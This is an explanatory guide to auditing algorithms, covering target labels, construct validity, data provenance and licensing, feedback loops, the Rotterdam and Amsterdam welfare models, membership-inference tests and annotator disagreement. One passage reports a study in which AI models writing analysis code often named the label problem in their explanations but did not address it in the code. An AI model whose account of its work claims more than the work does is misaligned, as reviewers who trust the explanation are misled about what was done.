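Hospitals used the software in the 2019 study to find the patients who would benefit most. They assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need, and used cost to measure need. A better measure of need would still leave the assumption that the neediest patients benefit most. A comatose patient on a ventilator has enormous needs, but phone calls from a community health worker can do little for them. Someone who has just started taking insulin may be less ill but benefit much more.

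Sheth and colleagues therefore trained a model to estimate how far care management would reduce each patient's emergency visits and hospital stays, and ranked patients by the estimated reduction. They compared two groups of clinics in Washington State, with 9,266 patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The clinics that switched to the new ranking had 92.4 fewer acute visits per 1,000 patient-months than expected from the clinics that kept ranking by risk.

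That is a large effect, but the clinics and Waymark, the company running the programme, chose which clinics would switch instead of assigning them at random. Waymark employs most of the researchers and earns its money from reducing such visits. The new ranking also applied only to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk of an acute visit. A very ill person who seldom reaches a hospital might not have entered that pool, so changing the label may not have fixed the old problem of access.

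### Auditing a label step by step

An auditor can turn the 2019 study into a general procedure:

1. Name the ideal target, which is what the people using the score want to know.
2. Name the actual target. This is the exact recorded outcome in the training data, including its time period. "Health risk" is too vague, while "total insurance spending next year" is precise enough.
3. Find a measure of the ideal that does not depend on the same record.
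4. Compare groups of people who received equal scores. If one group does worse on the independent measure, the score understates its need.
5. Retrain the model on a better label, keep everything else the same, and see who moves.

In an invented example, a clinic has eight patients and three places. Patients in group A get care easily and cost $2,000 a year per illness. Patients in group B get less care and cost $1,500 a year per illness. The model predicts each patient's cost perfectly.

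| Patient | Group | Illnesses | Cost, both predicted and actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | $12,000 |
| 2 | B | 7 | $10,500 |
| 3 | A | 4 | $8,000 |
| 4 | B | 5 | $7,500 |
| 5 | A | 3 | $6,000 |
| 6 | B | 4 | $6,000 |
| 7 | B | 2 | $3,000 |
| 8 | A | 1 | $2,000 |

The clinic enrols patients 1, 2 and 3. An auditor who checks the forecasts against actual costs finds no errors, but comparing patients 5 and 6, who have the same score, shows that the patient in group B has one more illness. A real audit would need to compare enough people at each score to rule out chance. When the algorithm is retrained to predict illnesses, patient 4 takes patient 3's place, and group B goes from one place to two.

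The fifth step also tests whether the label caused the problem. Amazon once built a hiring algorithm that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and the usual explanation is that past hiring decisions favoured men. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) suggest in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that, even with a perfectly fair label, the model could have used gender as a substitute for missing job-relevant information that is correlated with gender. Retraining the model on the same inputs with a sound label would separate the two explanations, because any penalty that remained could not have come from the old label.

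### Construct validity

Social scientists have long dealt with things they can't measure directly, such as intelligence or social class. They call such a thing a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures it. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea to algorithms and divided it into seven aspects. Here they are applied to spending as a measure of medical need:

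| Aspect | What an auditor asks | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Yes. Expensive patients are mostly ill. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No. Cost also depends on access to care. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | In general, but less well when comparing Black and White patients. |
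| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up a different construct? | Yes. It picks up differences in access that are related to race. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that its makers did not build in? | Not equally well. Patients with equal scores differed in health by race. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what is already known about the construct? | Poorly. Black patients averaged 1.90 active illnesses and White patients 1.20, yet their average scores were at the 52nd and 50th percentiles. |
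| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Hospitals pass over sicker patients. |

Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is a matter of degree, so the table helps an auditor see which kind of evidence is missing rather than giving a pass or a fail. A developer might defend a cost score by pointing out, correctly, that it looks sensible and correlates with illness, but that covers only two of the seven rows.

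Testing a model on new patients will not reveal a fault in the label if their labels have the same fault. Developers normally hold back some of the data during training and check the model's predictions against it afterwards, but the held-back patients have the same kind of label as the rest. If the label understates one group's need by a quarter, a model that predicts the label perfectly will understate it by a quarter too, and the test will show no error. A model that corrected the fault would score worse. Developers can add to the problem when they choose a target. Guerdan (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists for *Measurement as Bricolage*, and some had swapped one target for another when the first was hard to predict.

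Isley and colleagues measured how much of a label's bias a model can inherit. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme and treated the admissions officers' scores as correct. They then made a biased label by adding b points on average to men's scores and taking b points from women's. The model read the application text without a gender field. To measure its bias, the researchers had language models rewrite names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared the predictions for male and female versions of the same application. By their formula, the biased label adds

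2b × 0.91

to the gap between the two versions. The 0.91 is how much the rewriting changes the probability, judged from the text, that the applicant is a man. With b = 1 the false label separates equally good men and women by two points, and the model reproduces 1.82 of them. Measured against the false label, that would count as good prediction.

Checking one score against another can fail in the same way. In COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts, reoffending means "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This definition misses crimes that never lead to an arrest and counts false arrests as crimes. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS would probably agree with other scores trained on arrests, which would give a false sense of security.

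### A statistical test for the wrong target

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a test based on one row of the table. The auditor lists some outcomes that would be acceptable to predict and one that would not, such as race, then checks whether the model's score predicts the acceptable outcomes better than the unacceptable one.

Coston first converts the score into a separate probability for each outcome, so that a score built to predict grades can also forecast race. The test then gives each forecast a log loss, a penalty that is small when the forecast gave a high probability to what turned out to be true. For each person, it ranks the outcomes from best predicted to worst. The model passes if the unacceptable outcome ranks badly more often than chance would explain. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

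One of the models used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students would get above-median grades in their first year. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender but failed it for race, which it predicted better than any of the acceptable outcomes for 91% of applicants. A second model, trained to hide race from an adversary that tried to guess it, also failed.

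The 91% is less alarming than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data were white. A forecaster with no information about individual applicants could give each one a 93% chance of being white and incur a log loss of only 0.07 on each white applicant. An uninformed forecast has a log loss of 0.69 for an outcome that splits people in half, such as above-median grades. Converting the scores to probabilities does not remove this advantage for predictions of race, which may explain why the second model failed even though its scores had a correlation of only about 0.10 with race.

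Coston's other figures are better evidence against the first model. In a random pair of one white and one non-white applicant, the white applicant has the higher score 89% of the time. In a random pair of one student with above-median first-year grades and one without, the one with the better grades has the higher score only 63% of the time. Neither percentage depends on how common each group is, but the 63% figure does depend on how good a measure grades are, and Coston notes that a student's grades may depend on which school they attended.

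For COMPAS, the corresponding figures were 70% for rearrest, 69% for being under 25 and 68% for being Black. The test therefore could not establish that the score predicts rearrest better than it predicts youth or race. Coston adds that passing the test would not have made arrests a good measure of crime.

Other researchers have tried to compare labels using less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) returned to the care-management case with 1,024 records, 3% of those available, and reports that its method could still identify the least biased of the three labels. An auditor with limited access to a hospital's data could use such a method to choose which labels to study in full.

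### If the better label is also a proxy

A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because it depends partly on diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor get fewer of them. An opponent could say that the audit has only replaced one flawed label with another.

The procedure still works despite this objection if the auditor knows which way the new measure is likely to err. Suppose doctors miss some illnesses in group B, and the records show only four of patient 6's five illnesses. The audit still finds a gap between patients 5 and 6, and the true gap is larger. If Black patients' illnesses also went undiagnosed more often, the 2019 study underestimated the problem. An audit that finds no gap is less reassuring. If doctors had recorded only three of patient 6's illnesses, the two patients would have looked equally ill and the auditor would have cleared a faulty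 score.

Using several measures helps if they have different weaknesses. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) suggests checking whether a conclusion about a criminal justice score holds for both rearrest and failure to appear in court. Rearrest and reconviction would be a worse pair, since both usually begin with a decision by the police. In the care-management study, blood tests and blood pressure readings supported the count of conditions. These measures did not depend on a doctor's diagnosis, although patients still had to turn up for them.

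### If people disagree about the goal

Obermeyer and colleagues accepted that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for the manufacturer, since its customers ran the programme partly to save money. But such programmes save money by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget would therefore have had reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs. Predicting avoidable costs raised the share of Black patients in the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

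Going further, to 26.7%, means putting illness ahead of savings, and data cannot settle that choice. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such questions openly as questions of value, because otherwise they stay hidden in the mathematics, where the people affected by the system cannot see them. When the goal is in dispute, the auditor can still use the procedure by running it once for each version of the goal and reporting which patients would gain or lose a place.

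### If nobody recorded the outcome

The procedure is weakest where the third step is impossible. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that courts learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases that person, and that hospitals have a final diagnosis only for patients who were tested.

Sometimes an outcome exists for everyone, but past decisions have altered it. Patients who received care management may have stayed well because of it, so a model trained on the records will treat similar patients as low-risk. If Y is the recorded outcome, X the information about a patient, and T = 1 for those who received help, the hospital wants to know what would happen without help. Under certain assumptions, it can estimate this from the patients who got none:

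E[Y without help | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The expected outcome without help for a patient with characteristics X equals the average outcome among patients with the same characteristics who received no help. This holds only if X captures everything relevant that influenced who got help, and if every kind of patient had some chance of not getting it. If nurses chose patients who seemed frail in ways the records don't show, the estimate will be wrong.

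Developers now often ask AI models to write this kind of code. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks in healthcare, child welfare and employment. Without a hint, none of the six models tested in August dealt with the difference between the label and the real goal in the healthcare task, and five newer models did so in 2% of their answers. In 40% of answers, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not deal with it in the code. Auditors should therefore read the code and not rely on the explanation. When the request spelled out the target, the assumption and the method, the success rate across the tasks was 99–100%.

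Another approach is to keep the flawed label but restrict the inputs, so that the model has less chance to reproduce the bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* applies this idea to the care-management case. For admissions, Isley and colleagues had experts write hundreds of criteria, used a language model to score each application on them, and gave the prediction model those scores instead of the full text. This reduced disparities between groups and selected better applicants, as judged by the original admissions scores. However, an organisation with only biased scores could not make that check.

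For some outcomes, no method of filling in missing labels is good enough. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (*Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, 2025) studied 2,676 patients who had been resuscitated after cardiac arrest. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 61.7% of them, so nobody can know whether those patients would have recovered. The researchers tried ten ways of filling in the missing labels, some of which used the opinions of 38 experts. The resulting models performed about equally well on patients whose outcomes were known. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another put the chance above 10%. A hospital could not tell from its own records which model to trust, and a doctor might withdraw life support based on its prediction. The researchers recommend instead predicting an outcome that doctors can observe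 and would still find useful.

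## Where did the training data come from, and how can an auditor check?

A model can be trained to predict the right outcome and still go wrong because it learned from the wrong people. In the cardiac arrest study, doctors' decisions to withdraw life support determined whose recovery anyone could observe. Most training data depend on similar decisions, such as which patients to test, which posts to show or which claimants to investigate, and the model learns only from the results. To find those decisions, an auditor needs the data's provenance, which is the record of where the data came from, who made or labelled them, and how they later changed.

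### What a provenance record contains

Take an invented company that trains a model to score job applicants, using the files of people it has already hired.

| Entry | Question it answers | A fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the records, and what for? | All the CVs came from one recruitment agency. |
| Dates | What period do they cover? | Most are older than the job's current requirements. |
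| Selection rule | Who could have ended up in the data, and who couldn't? | Nobody whom the company rejected has a performance rating. |
| Consent and licence | Who allowed this use? | Applicants agreed to apply for a job, not to train a model. |
| Labelling | Who decided what counted as success, and on what instructions? | Managers used different scales. |
| Later changes | What did anyone delete, merge or fill in? | A script turned blank ratings into zeros. |

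The selection rule is the hardest entry to reconstruct afterwards, because an auditor can see a run of zeros in a dataset but can read every row without noticing who is missing.

Such record-keeping owes much to *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), in which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet manufacturers supply with an electronic component. The document answers questions about the dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. They advised creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they could still change the plan. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a datasheet also explain how and why missing values were filled in, so that the next user doesn't have to reconstruct this from the data.

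*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that creators of public datasets gave the most information about uses and motivation, and the least about collection and processing. This is understandable, since people who publish a dataset want others to use it, but an auditor would look for the selection rule in the information about collection and processing.

### Tracing public datasets

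The Data Provenance Initiative, a collective of volunteer researchers, has tested how much information about where data came from is preserved in practice. It began with licences, in which owners state what others may do with their work. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 text datasets used to fine-tune language models, which means training the models further on examples of the behaviour developers want.

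For each dataset, they gathered every licence listed in its paper and on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where developers share or catalogue their work. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data, ignoring any that covered only the accompanying code. If several applied, they used the strictest. They also went through about 500 academic papers to find where the text had originally come from.

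The three sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. Tracing reduced the share without a known licence to 31%, so most of the missing licences existed but the sites had not listed them.

The audit also reports that Hugging Face's labels were too permissive for 505 datasets, 27% of the total. Only 122 of these, 7% of the total, had a label that allowed commercial use and a licence that ruled it out. In 217 cases, the creators had restricted the use of the data and Hugging Face listed no licence. In another 164, it listed a commercial licence where the researchers could find none. Contributors had often mistaken the licence on the code for a licence on the data.

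Even a correct licence may describe only the last step in a dataset's history. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to 3,916 datasets and compared each licence with the terms of the original sources.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets whose own licence rules out commercial use | 25% | 33% | 32% |
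| Content with such a restriction on one of its sources | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Datasets with no licence or stated terms | 19% | 14% | 36% |

YouTube supplied 69% of the speech data and 71% of the video. Its terms forbid outsiders to scrape the site, even if a video's uploader chose a permissive licence. For text, the restriction often came from companies such as OpenAI, which bar people from using their models' output to build competitors. The middle row doesn't mean that nearly every word was off limits, since one restricted source may be a small part of a dataset. The researchers leave open whether courts would enforce such terms.

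Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell scraping programs, known as crawlers, which pages to leave alone. To check whether a developer ignored such a request, an auditor needs the file from the day the pages were collected, because owners can change their rules. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) used archived copies to track these files across 14,000 web domains. Among the largest sources of three popular text collections, the share of text that owners had completely closed to at least one AI organisation's crawler rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in the year to April 2024. But one of the three collections, C4, consists of pages crawled in April 2019, when a newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in 2023 may have had no such rule.

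More recent figures suggest that developers rarely pass on what records there are. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application, and 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. A few popular datasets caused much of this, so completing a small number of records would help a lot. ImageNet-1K, a collection of images with no declared licence, was used to train 243 models, which were used in 1,709 applications. The study could include only models whose developers list their training datasets, though. Just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face have such a list, and an auditor has no chain to follow for the rest. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that only 28% of models trained on datasets with a complete licence and copyright notice kept the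 notice.

None of these audits shows whether the data suit their purpose, because a dataset can be properly licensed and still be badly skewed. But a licence is about the easiest entry to check, since it's usually public and has a standard name. If licences are missing this often, the rules for selecting the data are probably missing even more often.

### Data that a ranker makes for itself

A ranking system learns from logs of what people did with the items that an earlier version of the system showed them. Engineers call this a feedback loop, because the system's past outputs shape the data for its next round of training.

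Suppose a video app has one slot and two videos. 5% of the people who see video A click on it, and 8% would click on video B if they saw it. The current ranker shows A to all 10,000 visitors, so A gets 500 clicks and B gets none. If engineers train the next ranker on clicks per video, it will learn to rank A above B and show A again. After a year, the log will have plenty of data on how people respond to A but still none on B.

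The engineers can break the loop by showing B to a random tenth of visitors. About 1,000 people then see B, of whom 80 click, while 9,000 see A, of whom 450 click. The raw counts still favour A by more than five to one, so the engineers also have to correct for exposure. They divide each video's clicks by the chance that a visitor saw it:

A: 450 ÷ 0.9 = 500

B: 80 ÷ 0.1 = 800

These are estimates of how many clicks each video would have received if all 10,000 visitors had seen it, and B now comes first.

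Comparing click rates would have given the same answer here, because every visitor had the same chance of seeing B. Usually the chances differ. Say that half of the 10,000 visitors are football fans, and that the app shows a football video to each fan with a probability of 50% and to everyone else with a probability of 10%. Fans click on it 10% of the time and others 2%. The log will contain 250 clicks from 2,500 fans and 10 clicks from 500 others, a click rate of 8.7%. Weighting each click by the chance of exposure gives

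250 ÷ 0.5 + 10 ÷ 0.1 = 600

or 6% of all visitors, which is the true average. The raw rate was too high because the ranker had already picked out the people most likely to click.

The correction has drawbacks. If B had been the worse video, with a click rate of 2%, showing it to 1,000 people would have lost the app about 30 clicks. Showing it to fewer people loses fewer clicks but makes the estimate noisier. If only one visitor in a hundred saw B, each of its 8 or so clicks would count for 100, and random variation would typically move the estimate of 800 by about 270 in either direction. The correction also requires an accurate figure for each item's chance of being seen, which is difficult to get when an item is so far down the page that many people never scroll to it. It doesn't work at all for an item that had no chance of being shown, because the formula would divide by zero.

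An auditor should therefore ask whether the logs record the items the ranker considered but didn't show, the version of the ranker that was running, and each item's chance of appearing. Without those chances, nobody can later do the division that corrects the data. For example, X occasionally lifts posts from small accounts, but this would help correct its training data only if the company also recorded how likely each lift was.

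### Rotterdam's welfare model

A city that investigates welfare claimants has the same problem, because it learns the truth only about the people it investigates.

From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam used a model, originally built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by the risk that something was wrong with their benefits. The city selected the top 1,000, on average, for investigation each year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, spent two years trying to obtain such a system and sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries. Only Rotterdam released the trained model. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead. The reporters found the real data, without names, in the code of the file containing the charts, where the city had included it by mistake.

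The data described 12,707 people the city had already investigated. The city had picked some at random, some because of anonymous tips, and others in themed checks, such as one on all the men in a particular postcode. About half of the 12,707 had broken a rule, compared with around 21% of people it checked at random.

This difference would have raised everyone's score, which matters little if a city only ranks people and investigates those at the top. It matters much more if the city selected people from different groups in different ways. Suppose 10% of men and 10% of women have broken a rule. The city investigates 1,000 men at random and 1,000 women because of tips, and 40% of the tips are right. Its data will show 100 offending men and 400 offending women, and a model trained on it will learn that women are four times as risky. To find out whether anything like this happened in Rotterdam,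 the reporters needed to know how the city had selected each person, but the city wouldn't tell them.

The reporters could see one imbalance in the training data for themselves. Based on their share of the welfare population, about 880 people in the data should have been under 27, but only 52 were. Yet being young raised a person's score more than any other characteristic. Counting each of the 52 people 17 times would correct the proportions, but the model would still be learning about young people from 52 cases. The reporters could have found the penalty for youth by testing the model alone, but they needed the data to see how few cases that penalty was based on.

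*Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED that the Pulitzer Center republished, explains how caseworkers' opinions became inputs. Of the model's 315 variables, 54 came from caseworkers' subjective assessments, including whether a person's clothes and make-up were suitable for a job application. One field for general comments became a 1 if the caseworker had written anything and a 0 if not, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the model would use their notes. Half the people had the code 0 for language, and the city didn't know what that code meant. A datasheet with one line for each variable would have revealed both faults.

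The reporters first compared how often the model placed different groups in the top 10% of scores. Parents appeared there 1.7 times as often as expected from their numbers. Next, the reporters made copies of the whole dataset, changed a single characteristic for everyone in each copy, and scored the copies. Making everybody a parent of one child put only 1.09 times the expected number in the top group, so most of the first gap came from other characteristics that parents tend to share. Changing gender or language alone had a larger effect. The model flagged people 1.25 times as often in the "female" copy as in the "male" one, and 2.2 times as often when everyone struggled with Dutch as when everyone was proficient.

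These tests show what the model penalised, but not whether those penalties were justified. Lighthouse Reports never got the outcomes of the investigations, so it couldn't check whether people with poor Dutch had broken the rules more often. The evidence on overall accuracy is better. The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than picking people at random, while Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who advised the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". If random checks find a problem in 21% of cases, the city's figure implies that the model found one in about 32%. That is better than guessing, but it means that about two thirds of the people the model selected had done nothing wrong.

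### After Rotterdam

Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, before the reporters published their findings. It also worked on a replacement, but gave up because it couldn't rule out that variables such as language skills would lead to discrimination, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch public list of government algorithms.

The same entry confirms that Rotterdam built a new model every year from the latest investigations, so the people one year's model picked out became training examples for the next. The city also kept some random checks going. These could have limited the damage if the developers had known which rows came from them and given those rows more weight. The city had no outcomes for people it had never investigated, so a larger random sample would have been more useful than data on all recipients, which a Dutch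 trade press article, Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI* ("Municipalities struggle with the ethical risks of AI"), suggests would have been more correct.

In *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023) ("Privacy watchdog raps Rotterdam on the knuckles"), a reply to a councillor, the city of Rotterdam objected to the word "fraud". It explained that the model chose people for a routine interview, separate investigators dealt with fraud, and most irregularities found in the interviews were mistakes. This is a reasonable correction to some of the coverage, but it also confirms that the model's label put a badly completed form in the same category as deliberate cheating.

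The register entry gives age as an example of information that the algorithm did not process, but Lighthouse Reports found from the city's internal evaluations that age was by far the most important variable in the last model. The entry may describe a different version, but either way, an auditor should check a provenance record against the data and the model whenever possible.

Lighthouse Reports studied a model that Amsterdam was developing to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The model learned from past investigations, and in a first test it was almost twice as likely to wrongly select people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city then changed how much each training example counted. For non-Western applicants, it gave less weight to applications that had deserved investigation and more to those that had not, and the gap nearly disappeared.

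In Amsterdam's live pilot in the summer of 2023, however, the retrained model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, but these didn't find problems at a much higher rate. More than half of the training examples had deserved investigation, whereas staff had normally flagged about 7% of recipients. Such a high share in the training data can inflate a model's scores, which mattered because the city flagged every application that scored above a fixed cutoff. The city shelved the project that November.

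Nobody established why the bias reversed. Amsterdam's weights evened out results between groups, whereas those in the video example used the chance of exposure to undo a known selection. The pilot is a reason to distrust weighting that evens out results, but it provides little evidence about weighting by the chance of exposure.

### Tests for missing records

If a company has lost its records or won't release them, an auditor can test the model itself for traces of the data. The available tests can show that certain records went into training, but not how people chose or labelled them. No such test would have revealed that Rotterdam's data included too few young people.

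Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular record. Models tend to predict the examples they were trained on slightly better than new ones, so the auditor checks whether the model's error on the record is unusually low. Because some records are easy for any model to predict, the auditor should compare that error with the errors of similar models trained without the record.

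An auditor needs a test's error rates to judge how likely it is that a flagged document was in the training data. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data, with a test that catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest (all invented figures). It will flag 60 documents correctly and 495 wrongly, so a flagged document has only an 11% chance of having been in the data. A stricter setting might wrongly flag just 0.1% but catch only 10%, giving about 10 correct flags and 10 wrong ones. An auditor who reports only the test's average accuracy would hide how many of its flags are wrong and how many training documents it misses.

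The test is also weak when a large model was trained on each document only once among billions, because a single pass may leave almost no trace. And it can flag documents that the model was never trained on. If the suspected documents are news articles from 2023 and the comparison articles are from 2026, the model may predict the older ones better because other training documents covered the same events.

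Dataset inference combines many weak signals of this kind. For example, a photo agency might have published 10,000 pictures and kept an unpublished shot from the same session as each one. For each pair, the auditor records which picture the model fits better. If the model never saw the published pictures, the published one should fit better in about 5,000 pairs, give or take 50. If it fits better in 5,200, that 52% rate is useless for judging any one picture, but a total that high would occur by chance only about once in 30,000 tries.

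That calculation assumes the two sets differ only in whether the agency published them. But photographers publish their best shots, and a model might fit sharp, well-lit pictures better whether or not it has seen them. The agency could avoid the problem by choosing at random which picture from each session to publish, but it would have to plan this before publishing.

Planted markers also need foresight, but they give the auditor an exactly known false-positive rate. A publisher makes up 1,000 random codes, picks one at random to put on its web pages, and keeps the other 999 secret. Later, the auditor measures the probability the model assigns to each code. If the published code was not in the training data, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking highest, regardless of how the model works or what else it learned.

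The rate of missed cases is much harder to know. Developers often filter out gibberish and repeated text, which may remove the code, and the test may not detect a code that appears only a few times even if it stays in the training data. The developer may therefore have used the marked text even if the test is negative. A positive result shows that the model learned from the marked text, but the developer may have taken it from another website that had copied the page. The auditor also needs to see the model's probabilities, and many companies release only its answers.

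## Whose judgement do the labels carry?

Even with a full provenance record for a dataset, an auditor may not know what its labels mean. Somebody wrote a definition of "toxic" or "helpful", other people applied it, a script merged their answers, and a model learned from the result. The standard for a label can shift at every step, and many training files keep only the merged answer.

### Google's written standard

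Few companies publish the definitions they give to annotators, but Google first released its guidelines for the third-party raters who judge its search results in 2015. The September 2025 version is 182 pages long, according to Grounding Page's *Google Search Quality Rater Guidelines*.

The guidelines contain value judgements. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* reproduces an earlier wording of one category, which covered topics that could harm groups of people or affect issues of public interest or trust in public institutions. Two conscientious raters with different politics could disagree about which topics fit that description.

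Google (2023) says that raters evaluate its ranking systems but that their ratings do not directly affect rankings. It describes a typical test in which a rater compares results from the current system with those from a proposed improvement, judging how well the pages in each set match the query. John Mueller of Google wrote in May 2026 that the rater guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". In *Google* (2026), Search Engine Roundtable replied that they are still a guide to what Google wants to rank.

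Both can be right. No rater can move a page up or down, but if Google is more likely to launch the changes that raters prefer, their standard will shape the rankings over time. An auditor can learn from the guidelines only what judgement Google asked for, and would need Google's launch records to find out how much the ratings count against other test results.

### What a majority vote removes

Most classifiers learn from labels directly. Typically, several annotators label each item, and the developer keeps the majority's answer and trains on it.

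In a hypothetical example, a company asks five people whether each of three comments is toxic. Three of the people belong to group A and two belong to group B. The first comment mocks group B.

| Comment | Group A's votes | Group B's votes | Label in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no, no, no | yes, yes | not toxic |
| 2 | no, no, no | no, no | not toxic |
| 3 | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes | toxic |

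The first two comments now have the same label, so a model cannot learn from the labels that one of them divided the annotators. If the model reproduces all three labels, its measured accuracy is 100%, but it matches all nine of group A's individual votes and only four of group B's six.

Majority voting underrepresents the minority's view even when panels are chosen at random. If 60% of the available annotators belong to group A and 40% to group B, group B will have a majority on about 32% of five-person panels. Comments that only group B considers toxic will therefore be labelled "toxic" about 32% of the time. With panels of eleven, the figure falls to 25%, so adding annotators makes the minority's view rarer in the labels. A model trained on these labels that flags comments only when it estimates the chance of toxicity to be above 50% will flag none of them with either panel size.

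The company could skip the vote and train on every individual answer. The share of "toxic" labels would rise to 40%, which is still below the cutoff. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jury Learning* that a model trained on separate answers also reduces its error by predicting the largest group's answer. Keeping the individual answers is necessary, but somebody still has to decide how to use them.

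Real disagreement among labellers is common enough to change a classifier's measured performance. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier scored 0.95 against majority labels, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers accounted for the people who had disagreed with the majority, the score fell to 0.73.

### Dialect and toxicity

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate-speech detectors. They estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. That likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" in one collection (0.42) and with the label "abusive" in the other (0.35).

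They then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, the first classifier flagged as offensive 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. These error rates are measured against the annotators' labels, so they leave out any bias in the labels themselves.

The correlations alone don't prove that annotators were wrong, because the researchers had to assume that neither dialect is inherently more toxic. They got better evidence from an experiment in which new annotators judged 1,351 tweets under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, 42.5% of answers about tweets in African American English said the tweet could offend somebody. The figure fell to 33.1% when annotators saw the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were encouraged to consider the author's likely race. The tweets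 were the same, so the labels depended partly on what whoever ran the task chose to mention. The lower figures aren't necessarily right, because although some annotators may have understood the tweets better, others may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced.

In a second study, *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) examined which annotators give which labels by asking 641 people to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. The more strongly people endorsed racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). People who thought hate speech was harmful rated the same posts more racist (0.53).

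The results for African American English were much weaker. Annotators' racist beliefs correlated at only 0.09 with calling those posts racist, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts. A company that balanced its panel by race without asking annotators anything else might therefore change few of these labels. But the comparison used only five posts in the dialect. In a larger set of 571 posts, conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as both more offensive and more racist.

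The same study compared annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector from Google's parent company. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers call the comparison a pilot. The lower correlation could also arise if the second group gave nearly every such post a high rating, which would leave little variation for any detector to match.

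### Choosing whose labels count

Gordon and colleagues built a system that makes the choice of annotators explicit. It learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. A moderator then specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury by race, gender and political affiliation. The system draws 100 juries that match this makeup, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

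Suppose that ratings run from 0 to 4 and the system flags a comment when the average is above 1. It predicts that jurors from group A would rate a comment 0.4 and jurors from group B would rate it 2.0 (invented figures). With b seats for group B, the average is

0.4 + 1.6 × b/12

Four jury seats give a score of 0.93, so the comment stays up, and five give 1.07, so it comes down. The system can search for the smallest change of jury that would reverse a decision, which gives an auditor a precise way to describe how much the decision depends on who made it.

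The individual predictions were reasonably good, missing people's actual ratings by an average of 0.61 on the same scale of 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

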